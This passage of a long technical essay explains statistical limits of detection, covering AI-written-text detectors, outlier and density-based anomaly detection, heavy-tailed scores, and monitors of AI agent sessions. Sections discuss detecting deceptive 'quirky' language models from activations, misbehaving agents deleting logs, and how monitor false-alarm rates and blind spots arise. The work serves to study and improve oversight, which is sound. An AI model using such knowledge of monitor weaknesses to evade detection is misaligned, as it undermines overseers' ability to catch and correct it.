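These shared habits matter because averaging an author's scores over many texts does not remove their effect. An author's baseline is the average score that author would get over a very large number of texts. In the bell-curve example, every human had a baseline of 0. Suppose instead that baselines vary across accounts with a spread of 0.2, and that using a language model raises an account's baseline by 0.2. Individual texts still vary around the baseline with a spread of 1.

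| Texts per account | TV, shared baseline | Detected at 1% false alarms | TV, varying baselines | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.7% | 0.08 | 1.7% |
| 25 | 0.38 | 9% | 0.28 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.68 | 37% | 0.35 | 8% |
| 400 | 0.95 | 95% | 0.37 | 9% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 100% | 0.38 | 9% |

With one text, the variation between accounts has almost no effect on detection, because the variation between texts is much larger. Over 400 texts, the variation between texts mostly averages out, and the variation between accounts accounts for nearly all the remaining uncertainty. A long record can show that an account averages 0.2, but not whether its owner has a baseline of 0.2 or has a baseline of 0 and uses a language model. Even an unlimited number of texts from one account therefore allows no better detection than 25 texts would if everyone shared one baseline.

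Chakraborty and colleagues' extension of their theorem to dependent texts does not cover this case. It divides the texts into independent blocks and allows dependence only within a block, with a strength ρ between 0 and 1. All the texts from one author share a baseline, so they form a single block. The error bound then holds only if ρ is less than about half of δ, or 0.04 in this example. But ρ is the weight that the average of earlier texts should get in predicting the next one, and when baselines vary, that weight grows with the length of the record, from about 0.04 after one text to 0.94 after 400.

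The ceiling of 0.38 depends on machine-assisted accounts varying as much as human ones, as they might if users prompt models in their own styles or revise the output. If all machine text had the same baseline, a long enough record would separate it from nearly every human's writing, because few people would share that exact baseline. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) offers some evidence that machine text keeps a recognizable style: human writing and paraphrased machine text become separable as the number of documents grows, even though single documents are hard to classify. The paper recommends judging an author or account on several writing samples, which many institutions already have. Extra samples help less if machine-assisted accounts differ widely from each other. A detector that could compare new work with the same author's writing from before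 any use of a language model could avoid the ceiling altogether.

### The cost of breadth

Differences between people matter even when misuse is much easier to detect. Suppose honest cases score 0 on average, with a spread of 1, and misuse adds 3 to the score. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1 percent of honest cases and catches 75 percent of misuse.

If people's baselines vary with a spread of 2, and each person's own cases still vary around that baseline with a spread of 1, the combined spread is √(2² + 1²), or 2.24. To keep false alarms at 1 percent, the threshold has to rise to 5.20, and detection falls to about 16 percent. Leaving the threshold at 2.33 would still catch 62 percent of misuse but flag 15 percent of honest cases. Misuse still adds 3 units, but the TV between honest and misuse cases falls from 0.87 to 0.50.

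Narrowing the range of legitimate behavior does not always make detection easier, because it can also bring that behavior closer to the model's. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) gives the example of asking students for a 500-word summary of the same article. Their summaries will resemble each other more than essays on personal experience would, but a language model's summary will probably resemble them too. Reflective essays vary more from student to student, but most of them are also further from what the model would write. Garland argues this but does not measure it. The argument fits the bell-curve example, where detection depends on the size of the shift relative to the spread.

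### Protecting every subgroup

When the false-alarm rate averages 1 percent, it can still be much higher for some people. In the population with varying baselines, a threshold of 5.20 almost never flags honest cases from someone with a baseline of 0, but it flags 11 percent of honest cases from someone with a baseline of 4, which is two spreads above average. People with baselines of 4 or more make up only 2.3 percent of the population but account for about three quarters of all false alarms.

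Holding the false-alarm rate at 1 percent for a person with a baseline of 4 would require raising the threshold to 6.33, which would cut detection from 16 to 7 percent. People with even higher baselines would still have false-alarm rates above 1 percent. A bell curve has no upper end, so no single threshold could keep the rate at or below 1 percent for everyone and still detect anything.

Garland derives a more general version of this result for universities. Earlier analyses compare one human distribution with one machine distribution, but "a student wrote this" could refer to as many distributions as there are students, and the marker does not know which one applies. Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis. The inequality D ≤ F + TV applies to each student separately. If a student's writing is within a TV of δ of machine output, that student's false-alarm rate is at least D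 − δ. If a share s of students are that close, then

average false-alarm rate ≥ s × (D − δ)

In Garland's example, the detector catches 80 percent of machine essays, and 10 percent of students write essays within a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05 from the machine's. For those students, the false-alarm rate is at least 75 percent. The average rate across all students is therefore at least 7.5 percent, or 750 false accusations if 10,000 students each submit one honest essay.

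Suppose the university allows a false-alarm rate of at most 1 percent. If this limit applies to the average across students, Garland's formula allows a detection rate of up to 15 percent. If it applies to every student, detection cannot exceed 0.01 + 0.05, or 6 percent. The formula for the average depends on how many students write like the machine, so if only 1 percent were that close to it, the formula would allow detection rates up to 100 percent. The limit for every student would still be 6 percent, because it depends only on the student whose writing is closest to the machine's.

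These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how many students' writing falls within a given total variation distance (TV) of a language model's. Garland argues that the values are plausible, partly because several detectors in one test flagged most essays by non-native English writers. But high false-alarm rates could also come from poor detectors.

Chakraborty and colleagues see human diversity as an advantage for detection. A language model is unlikely to match the whole range of human writing exactly, so the TV between machine text and all human writing should stay above zero. But that gap does not protect individual students, because a model can differ from most people and still write like some of them. Garland's limit would therefore remain even if language models stopped improving.

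The same inequality applies to groups. If G is a group's pooled writing, the group's average false-alarm rate is at least D minus the TV between G and machine text. To prove that false alarms must be common for the group, a university would need to know that this TV is small. It can't learn this by training a classifier to separate the group's essays from machine essays, because an accuracy of a on equal numbers of each shows only that TV is at least 2a − 1, and a low accuracy could just mean that the classifier is bad.

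Garland therefore recommends measuring the false-alarm rate on essays known to be human, separately for each group and type of assignment, and setting separate thresholds. A higher threshold for a vulnerable group protects its honest members without weakening detection for everyone else, but the detector then misses more of the machine essays that the group submits. Checking each group also takes far more data than checking the average. By the 3/n limit given earlier, about 300 human essays with no false alarms would show that one rate is below 1 percent, so checking ten groups on three types of assignment would take about 9,000.

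## Rarity: what outlier detectors measure

The best possible detector ranks cases by the likelihood ratio m(x)/h(x), where m(x) is the target distribution and h(x) is the benign one, but nobody can estimate m(x) for an attack that has never happened. An outlier detector uses only an estimate of h(x) and flags cases that are improbable under it. It finds targets only if they are improbable under that estimate, and benign data contain no information about where targets lie.

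### Level sets and minimum-volume sets

For amounts, times and other continuous measurements, h(x) is a probability density, or probability per unit of measurement. If 2 percent of payments fall between €40 and €41, the density there is about 0.02 per euro. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as a point where this density is low:

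flag x if h(x) ≤ τ

The points with a density above the threshold τ form a density level set. If this set contains 99 percent of benign cases, the false-alarm rate is 1 percent. The set is also a minimum-volume set, meaning that no smaller region contains as many benign cases. For a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the smallest region that holds 95 percent of the probability runs from −1.96 to 1.96.

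A detector can approximate this rule without calculating a density. Some methods learn only the boundary of the level set, which takes fewer examples. Others measure how far a case lies from its nearest neighbors in the training data, since a large distance implies a low density.

### The assumption about targets

If targets are equally likely everywhere in the range of the features, m(x) is a constant c and the likelihood ratio is c/h(x). The ratio is then highest where the benign density is lowest, so the outlier rule is optimal. Under this assumption, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the rule gives the highest achievable AUROC, and *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) proves that it catches the most targets at any fixed false-alarm rate.

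Strictly, the rule requires only that m(x)/h(x) rises whenever h(x) falls. But someone who knows nothing about the targets has no reason to expect that, and the usual default is to assume they are spread evenly. Ruff and colleagues note that several well-known methods assume an even spread without stating it.

Suppose the honest payments on one card follow a bell curve with a mean of €50 and a standard deviation of €15. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the outlier rule flags payments below about €11 or above about €89. The table compares a careless thief with one who has seen the cardholder's statements.

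| Fraudulent payments | Caught at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from €0 to €200 | 61% | 0.88 |
| Bell curve around €50 with a spread of €7.50 | Almost none | 0.30 |

The second thief's payments are more typical of the cardholder than the cardholder's own, so the outlier score does worse than guessing. Even a detector designed around this thief's habits, which would flag payments within 19 cents of €50, would catch only 2 percent of the fraud at the same false-alarm rate. Catching this thief requires another feature, such as the delivery address.

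Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about the targets, because the targets might all lie inside whatever region a detector accepts as normal.

### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

A point anomaly is a single case that is improbable by itself, such as a payment of €9,000 on a card whose payments rarely exceed €100. A contextual anomaly is improbable only in its circumstances. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which is normal in Antarctica but not in the Amazon rainforest. A collective anomaly is a group of cases that is improbable together, although each case may look normal. Thirty payments of €50 within an hour would be one, so a thief who keeps each payment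 small could still stand out by spending too often.

Detecting each kind of outlier requires a different density: the density of a single case, of a case given its context, or of a whole group. The same payment can therefore be an outlier under one density and ordinary under another.

Ruff and colleagues also separate low-level anomalies, such as a cut in a carpet's texture, from semantic ones, such as a photo of a dog among photos of cats. Compared pixel by pixel, a white cat can resemble a white dog more than it resembles other cats. Finding semantic anomalies therefore requires features that represent meaning, which are hard to learn without labels.

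### When outliers hide other outliers

The calculations above assume that every training case is benign. In practice, the training data often include unnoticed targets, a problem Ruff and colleagues call contamination.

Suppose 5 percent of the payments in the training data are frauds of €500. A bell curve fitted to all the payments has a mean of about €73 instead of €50 and a spread of €99 instead of €15. The same rule now accepts anything up to €328, so a later fraud of €300 passes. If the €500 frauds make up 15 percent of the training data, the limit rises to €533 and they also pass, an effect statisticians call masking.

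Robust methods use statistics that a few extreme values hardly affect. With 5 percent contamination, for example, the median payment rises by only about €1. A detector can also draw a tighter boundary around the densest region, which leaves more of the contamination outside but raises the false-alarm rate.

### Typical cases are not the most probable ones

Density becomes harder to interpret when each case has many features. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but its probability is about 1 in 10^222, so nobody will ever see it. Almost every real sequence has between 550 and 650 heads. Each of these is much less probable than all heads, but there are vastly more of them. A detector that flagged only improbable sequences would treat all heads as the most normal result.

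The same is true of bell curves. If a case has d independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest where every feature is 0, but when d is large, nearly all cases lie about √d from that point. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, which would put typical cases about 55 units from the peak and almost none within 50. The region that contains nearly all the probability is called the typical set.

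Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that density can fail to identify outliers among real images. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, and calculated the likelihood (the density under the model) of new images. Photos of house numbers, from a dataset called SVHN, had higher likelihoods than the photos of animals and vehicles. The difference averaged about 1.1 bits per feature, or a factor of roughly 2^3,300 for a whole image.

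The same thing happened with other pairs of datasets and with two other types of model, and averaging five models did not prevent it. Images of a single color had the highest likelihood. But a model trained on house numbers gave lower likelihoods to animals and vehicles, so the effect was not symmetric.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this with an approximate analysis of a simplified version of Glow. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less, so they "sit inside" the distribution of the other photos. The careful thief's payments sit inside the distribution of the cardholder's payments in the same way. Consistent with this explanation, making images grayer raised their likelihood.

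### Changing the description changes the outliers

The problem would remain even with a perfect estimate of h(x) and only one feature. Suppose the natural logarithms of honest payments in euros follow a bell curve centered on ln(50), with a standard deviation of 1. Measured in euros, a €2 payment has about 1.5 times the density of a €200 payment, so the €200 payment looks more suspicious. Measured in logarithms, the €200 payment has about 68 times the density of the €2 payment, so the €2 payment looks more suspicious. The payments and their probabilities are the same, but the logarithmic scale spreads small amounts further apart, which lowers their density.

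Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that with unlimited data, a detector's verdict should not depend on how the data is described. They prove that density violates this principle. For continuous data whose density is never zero, a suitable reversible re-description can produce almost any ranking of the cases. One re-description gives every case the same density. If the data has at least two features, another can swap an outlier with an ordinary case while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

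The paper illustrates the problem with an image of mostly black pixels. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and these would look odd to a viewer. But the white pixels are all nearly the same color, while the black ones cover a range of shades 1,000 times larger, so the two groups have equal density. A density-based detector would flag only a few dark gray pixels that a viewer would hardly notice.

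The likelihood ratio avoids this difficulty because changing from euros to logarithms multiplies m(x) and h(x) by the same factor, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh therefore recommend comparing h(x) with an explicit background distribution. This requires a guess about how the targets are distributed, but so does the plain outlier rule. It implicitly assumes that targets are spread evenly over the chosen scale, and an even spread over euros is not even over logarithms.

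A better estimate of h(x) can make detection worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which benign cases are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Using the exact benign density gives an AUROC of 0.86, because it flags very low values as well as high ones, and very low values are almost always benign. An incorrect model centered far below 0 flags only high values and reaches 0.92, the best possible. Li and colleagues also found that detection using an image classifier's features steadily improved as they made their model of the benign features worse.

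### What later work has repaired

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed flagging cases whose likelihood is far above or below the average. This method would catch the run of 1,000 heads, and it succeeded in several of the image tests where plain likelihood had failed.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of those failures. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the models. They assume familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap, so a perfect model of animals and vehicles would give house numbers a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise makes every image possible under both distributions. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a more general typicality test works well in the earlier settings, so the failures do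 not by themselves prove the models are wrong.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains why image models assign high likelihoods to some unfamiliar images but never generate them. Likelihood here is a probability density, and probability is density times volume, so a region with 1,000 times the density of another but a billionth of its volume has only a millionth of its probability. Simple images can occupy such small regions because they vary in fewer ways. The paper's detector therefore accepts an image only if its likelihood is high and the model allows enough kinds of variation around it.

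The basic failure persists in newer models. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained a modern image model on CIFAR-10 and tested four scores, three of which appear below.

| Score | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Typicality | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| New noise test | 0.95 | 0.67 |

Bomatter and colleagues use a model that turns random noise into images through reversible steps. Their test runs these steps backwards and checks whether the resulting 3,072 numbers look like independent values from a bell curve. It does much better than likelihood, but it wrongly flags some ordinary photos with large plain backgrounds, and its result on faces is still weak. They shrank the faces to the size of the other photos, because enlarging small images adds a blur that a detector can use to tell them apart. In earlier work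 that they cite, removing this clue reduced another detector's AUROC on the same pair of datasets from 0.999 to 0.502.

Likelihood works better on tables of measurements, the usual form of payment and network data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested it on 47 such datasets in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, and its average AUROC of 0.86 was the highest of 14 methods. They count a failure as counterintuitive only if most other methods beat likelihood by a clear margin, which excludes datasets that are hard for every method. Such failures were rare, which they attribute to weaker correlations and fewer features, usually under 100.

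This is good evidence that the image failures do not carry over to most tables, but 0.86 may be too high an estimate for actual use. Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximize its average AUROC on these same datasets. A bank looking for an unknown type of fraud has no labelled cases to use for choosing settings this way.

### When detection of unfamiliar cases can be learned

A different approach is to ask whether any method could learn the task. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, develops a theory that Fang and colleagues first published in 2022. Its main premises are:

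- The training data contain only benign cases.
- In use, benign cases and targets arrive mixed together. Their two distributions are unknown, but they belong to some set of possible pairs.
- With enough examples, the learner's expected error must come as close as desired to that of the best rule available to it.
- The number of examples required for a given accuracy must be the same for every pair in the set.

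Fang and colleagues proved that no useful learner can meet these demands if the set includes every possible pair. The essay example from the discussion of overlap shows why. Suppose the cheats might use either the language model described there, half of whose essays are formulaic, or a second one that writes more eccentric essays than students do (5 percent formulaic, 15 percent ordinary and 80 percent eccentric). A detector trained only on student essays, however many it has, learns the same rule whichever model the cheats use, because its training data are the same. But the best rule flags formulaic essays if they use the first model and eccentric essays if they use the second. If half of all essays come from a machine, the lowest possible error rates are 30 percent for the first model and 35 percent for the second, and no single rule achieves both.

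Ruling out overlap removes this conflict, but learning can still fail. Suppose benign cases come in N equally common kinds, and targets always belong to other kinds. After seeing n benign examples, the learner flags every kind it has not seen, because it cannot tell an unseen benign kind from a target. This catches all targets but also flags a share (1 − 1/N)^n of benign cases. With 1,000 examples, the false-alarm rate is 0.004 percent if there are 100 benign kinds and 99.9 percent if there are a million. If N has a known upper limit, some fixed number of examples is enough, so the task is learnable.

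*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) also considers a weaker, "non-uniform" form of learnability, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the problem. Several of the negative results become positive under this definition. In the example, about 4.6N examples bring the false-alarm rate down to 1 percent for any particular N, but no single number works for every N. In practice, someone who does not know N cannot tell when they have enough training data.

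Knowing the targets can also restore learnability. If only one target distribution is possible and the learner knows it, the learner only needs to estimate h(x) to calculate the likelihood ratio. A common practical substitute is to train on examples of other unfamiliar cases. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes estimating the level set directly as obviously better than training against random noise. In its image experiments, direct estimation had no such advantage over training against ordinary photos.

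But the examples have to resemble what the detector is meant to catch. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### Unusual activity inside language models

Outlier detection can also use a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. If a model produces a deceptive answer through unusual internal computation, a detector might flag it even when the answer looks normal. Such a detector would need only examples of trusted behavior.

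*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests this idea on models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, most methods had an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.6. The best result, 0.81, came from combining scores across the layers of a Mistral model, but the same method reached only 0.57 on a model from Meta. Another method reached 0.73 at the Mistral model's best layer but averaged 0.55 across layers. Choosing that layer requires labelled anomalies, which a company looking for unknown misbehavior would not have.

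Image classifiers have a similar problem, and Li and colleagues trace part of it to what the networks learn. A network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart can do so without representing the difference between cats and dogs. When they used its activations to detect dogs, the AUROC was only 0.54.

Even when activations contain the relevant difference, it may be hard to detect among many irrelevant ones. Keeping only the most useful directions in the activations raised the AUROC of one standard method by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the targets, and directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images often hurt performance on another. Results improved slowly as networks got larger. In the largest network tested, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar activations still fell more than 5 percentage points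 short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of images.

Unfamiliar text is also hard to detect from such internal features. Kim and colleagues applied their likelihood method to numerical summaries that pretrained networks produced from text. Its AUROC on four text datasets ranged from 0.50 for film reviews to 0.76 for news articles, compared with an average of 0.86 on ordinary tables.

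## Heavy tails and new kinds of legitimate behavior

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold. This works well when legitimate cases thin out quickly as scores rise, but badly when they have a heavy tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. *Distributed Nonparametric Sequential Spectrum Sensing under Electromagnetic Interference* (2014), a paper on finding radio signals amid noise, classifies the bell curve and the exponential distribution as light-tailed. Its heavy-tailed examples include the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, and the Pareto distribution, whose tail shrinks as a power of x.

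Noise in precise instruments can have heavy tails too. *A Student-t based filter for robust signal detection* (2011) examined noise from LIGO's gravitational-wave detector in Livingston. The heavy-tailed Student's t distribution fitted the noise better than a bell curve did, though not perfectly.

### One detector, two distributions

Suppose honest cases have scores centered on 0, and misconduct adds 3 to the score. The honest scores follow either a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 or Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails). The two curves are similar near the middle, with 68 percent of honest cases within 1 unit of zero under the bell curve and 61 percent under Student's t. They differ much more in the tails, where about 1 honest case in 3.5 million scores above 5 under the bell curve, compared with 1 in 130 under Student's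 t.

The table shows what happens as the threshold rises, with precision calculated for a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

| False-alarm rate | Bell curve: threshold | Targets caught | Precision | Student's t: threshold | Targets caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 | 75% | 7% | 4.5 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 46% | 32% | 10.2 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 3.7 | 24% | 70% | 22.2 | 0.015% | 0.15% |

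Under the bell curve, a stricter threshold misses more targets but makes each alarm more likely to be correct. Under Student's t, it misses nearly all the targets and makes each alarm less likely to be correct. At the strictest setting, a target is only about 1.5 times as likely as an honest case to raise an alarm.

Part of this drop occurs because the t distribution is wider overall, with a standard deviation of 1.73. If legitimate behavior followed a bell curve that wide, a detector would catch 9 percent of targets at a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate. The extra width therefore explains the drop from 46 to 9 percent, and the shape of the tail explains the rest.

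### Why a higher threshold stops helping

For the bell curve, the likelihood ratio is

m(x)/h(x) = exp(3x − 4.5)

This grows without limit. It is about 36,000 at a score of 5 and 120 billion at a score of 10. Student's density, in the form that *Monotone tail and moment ratio properties of Student's family of distributions* (2011) gives, is proportional to 1/(1 + x²/3)² for 3 degrees of freedom, so the ratio becomes

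m(x)/h(x) = ((3 + x²) / (3 + (x − 3)²))²

Setting its derivative to zero gives x² − 3x − 3 = 0, whose positive solution is x = 3.79. The ratio peaks there at 22.96, then falls to 3.9 at a score of 10 and 1.1 at a score of 100, because x² dominates both the numerator and the denominator. Honest scores sometimes reach 100 anyway, so the 3 units added by misconduct make a score of 100 only slightly more likely.

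This maximum limits precision, as it did for the essays. With 1 target per 1,000 cases, precision cannot exceed 22.96/(999 + 22.96), or about 2.2 percent, for any rule based on this score. A plain threshold reaches at most 1.7 percent precision when set at about 3.1, where it flags 2.7 percent of honest cases.

The best rule would flag scores in a window around 3.79 but not higher ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the window runs from about 3.75 to 3.84 and catches 2.3 percent of targets, eight times as many as the plain threshold. But the rule works only if the designer knows the size of the shift, and a security team would find it hard to justify ignoring the most extreme cases.

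The same problem arises with any long-tailed distribution, not just Student's t. A distribution is long-tailed if, for any fixed shift s, the chance of exceeding c − s divided by the chance of exceeding c approaches 1 as c grows. If misconduct adds s to the score, those two chances are the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at threshold c, so a very high threshold flags misconduct and honest cases at almost the same rate. Taking logarithms of the scores does not help, because it leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged.

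### When the result fails

A large enough shift makes detection practical even with heavy tails. If misconduct adds 10 instead of 3, the largest possible likelihood ratio rises from 23 to about 1,250, and the highest achievable precision rises to 55 percent.

Targets may also have a wider spread, for example if misconduct multiplies the size of a score. *New Probabilistic Inequalities from Monotone Likelihood Ratio Property* (2010) proves that, for two Student distributions that differ only in spread, the likelihood ratio keeps rising with the size of the score. *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026) derives the limit of this ratio. With 3 degrees of freedom, the limit is the cube of the ratio between the spreads. Doubling the spread therefore limits the likelihood ratio to 8, and a fivefold spread limits it to 125, which gives a precision of at most 11 percent at the same base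 rate.

If targets have a heavier tail than honest cases, the ratio has no upper limit. With 2 degrees of freedom for targets and 3 for honest cases, it eventually grows in proportion to the score. Raising the threshold then keeps improving precision but catches fewer targets.

A detector can avoid this problem by looking for a behavior that honest agents almost never show. Suppose a fifth of misbehaving agents delete their own logs, and only 1 honest agent in 100,000 does. Log deletion then has a likelihood ratio of 20,000. If 1 agent in 1,000 misbehaves, 95 percent of the agents that delete their logs are misbehaving, however widely honest agents vary in other respects.

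### How much the work of AI agents varies

The work of AI agents has long tails by several measures. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 948,400 sessions from two weeks on a general-purpose agent platform. The median session made two requests to a language model, but 5 percent made 76 or more and 1 percent made 250 or more. The busiest 5 percent of sessions made 56 percent of all requests.

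*Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in Microsoft 365. The median session of its coding agent had 14 logged events, while the 99th-percentile session had 963. In a research agent, the median pause between model calls was about 8 seconds, but one pause in a hundred lasted 20 minutes or more, and the longest was 7.9 days.

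People also differ in how much work they give to agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. On one day in June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours, which is possible because one person can run several agents at once. Even the same request can lead to very different amounts of work. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier research in which identical runs of one prompt differed 30-fold in tokens used.

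People use AI for a wide range of tasks, but some are much more common than others. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) classed 67 percent of 177,000 tools that developers had published for agents as software and IT tools. Anthropic reports that software engineering made up nearly half of agents' tool calls on its public interface, and that no other field exceeded a few percent. Anthropic also counted more than 3,000 distinct work tasks in conversations on Claude.ai, and the ten most common made up 24 percent of conversations.

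These figures measure activity, not suspicion scores, and a few percentiles are not enough to distinguish a log-normal tail from a Pareto one. A monitor that reads a whole 963-event session may correctly give it a low score. But a monitor that checks each event separately, with an independent 0.01 percent chance of a false alarm each time, flags 0.14 percent of honest 14-event sessions and 9 percent of honest 963-event sessions. A heavy tail in session length can therefore lead to more false alarms even if no single event is unusual.

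### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

Legitimate cases can also be new in kind, not just extreme in amount. The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds that a sample does not contain, so it equals the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center, in the 1940s. Their estimate, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) states in modern notation, is

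missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases

Suppose a company has records of a million agent sessions, and 30,000 of them are each the only one of their kind. Any of the million sessions could have arrived last, and it would have been new at that point only if no other session shared its kind, which is true of 3 percent of them. About 3 percent of future sessions should therefore be of a new kind.

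On average, the estimate is slightly too high, by at most 1/n after n cases. If kind j has probability pⱼ, the expected missing mass is the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ over all kinds, and the expected value of the estimate is the same sum with n − 1 in place of n. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error is about 0.6/n. For a million sessions, the typical error is no more than 0.08 percentage points.

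That is accurate enough for a missing mass of 3 percent, but not necessarily for one of 0.01 percent. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution, even with unlimited data.

A monitor that flags every new kind of session would have a false-alarm rate of about 3 percent. Even if every bad session were of a new kind, the likelihood ratio of an alarm would be only 1/0.03, or about 33. If 1 session in 10,000 were bad, the next million sessions would produce 100 real alarms and about 30,000 false ones, a precision of 0.3 percent.

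More data reduces the missing mass, but often slowly. Suppose the frequency of the rarer kinds falls with the square of their rank, so that the 20,000th most common kind is a quarter as frequent as the 10,000th. The missing mass then falls with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it from 3 to 0.3 percent would take 100 million sessions.

### What counts as a new kind

The 3 percent also depends on how the company sorts its sessions. No session is ever new if they all go in one category, such as "computer work", and nearly all are new if each exact transcript is its own category. Like a looser threshold, broader categories reduce false alarms but make it more likely that a bad session will fall into a familiar category and be missed.

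The sorting method matters as much as the number of categories. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that groups the steps of agents' work. One of its methods assigns each new step to the nearest existing cluster, however far away that is, so nothing ever counts as new. Another matches text patterns and leaves a step unassigned if none fits. On the same data, a company could get a novelty rate of zero with the first method and a substantial one with the second.

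*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the Good–Turing idea to failures to decide when a developer has tested an agent enough. The paper allows several definitions of a "new" failure: one in a category that has not come up before, one that differs enough from earlier failures by some measure of similarity, or one that needs a fix the developer has not yet made. The last definition makes the categories less arbitrary by tying them to a practical decision.

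The main experiment used 5,001 sessions from the SWE-chat collection. A language model searched the 1,033 sessions with low success scores for concrete failures, and clustering its descriptions produced 538 categories. The categories averaged fewer than two sessions each, so many failures were one of a kind. Simulated testing required an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure below 10 percent.

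That bound remains valid however often the developer checks it, whereas an ordinary Good–Turing bound holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. Carefully labeling all those sessions would be expensive. When an imperfect automatic labeler did most of the labeling, the number of careful labels fell to 896, but testing took 8,943 sessions.

### Setting a threshold from the tail

Setting a threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 is hard with only 10,000 benign scores, because it depends on the single highest one. Extreme value theory instead uses the shape of the upper tail to estimate how often still higher scores will occur. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) describes the main result, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. For most common distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level u approximately follow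 a generalized Pareto distribution:

chance that an excess is greater than y ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ the shape of the tail. A positive ξ means a tail that shrinks as a power of the score, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative value means that scores have an upper limit. If a share q of benign scores exceeds u, the threshold for a false-alarm rate of F is

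threshold = u + (σ/ξ) × ((F/q)^(−ξ) − 1)

For Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, ξ is 1/3 and 2 percent of honest scores exceed 3.48. A sample of 10,000 scores therefore has about 200 excesses, and a fit to them might put σ at 1.3. The formula then gives a threshold of 22.4, close to the exact 22.2. But sampling error in 200 excesses could easily change the estimate of ξ to 0.2 or 0.5. With the same σ, an estimate of 0.2 would give a threshold of 15.7 and nearly three times the intended false-alarm rate, while an estimate of 0.5 would give a threshold of 37.7 and about a fifth of the intended rate.

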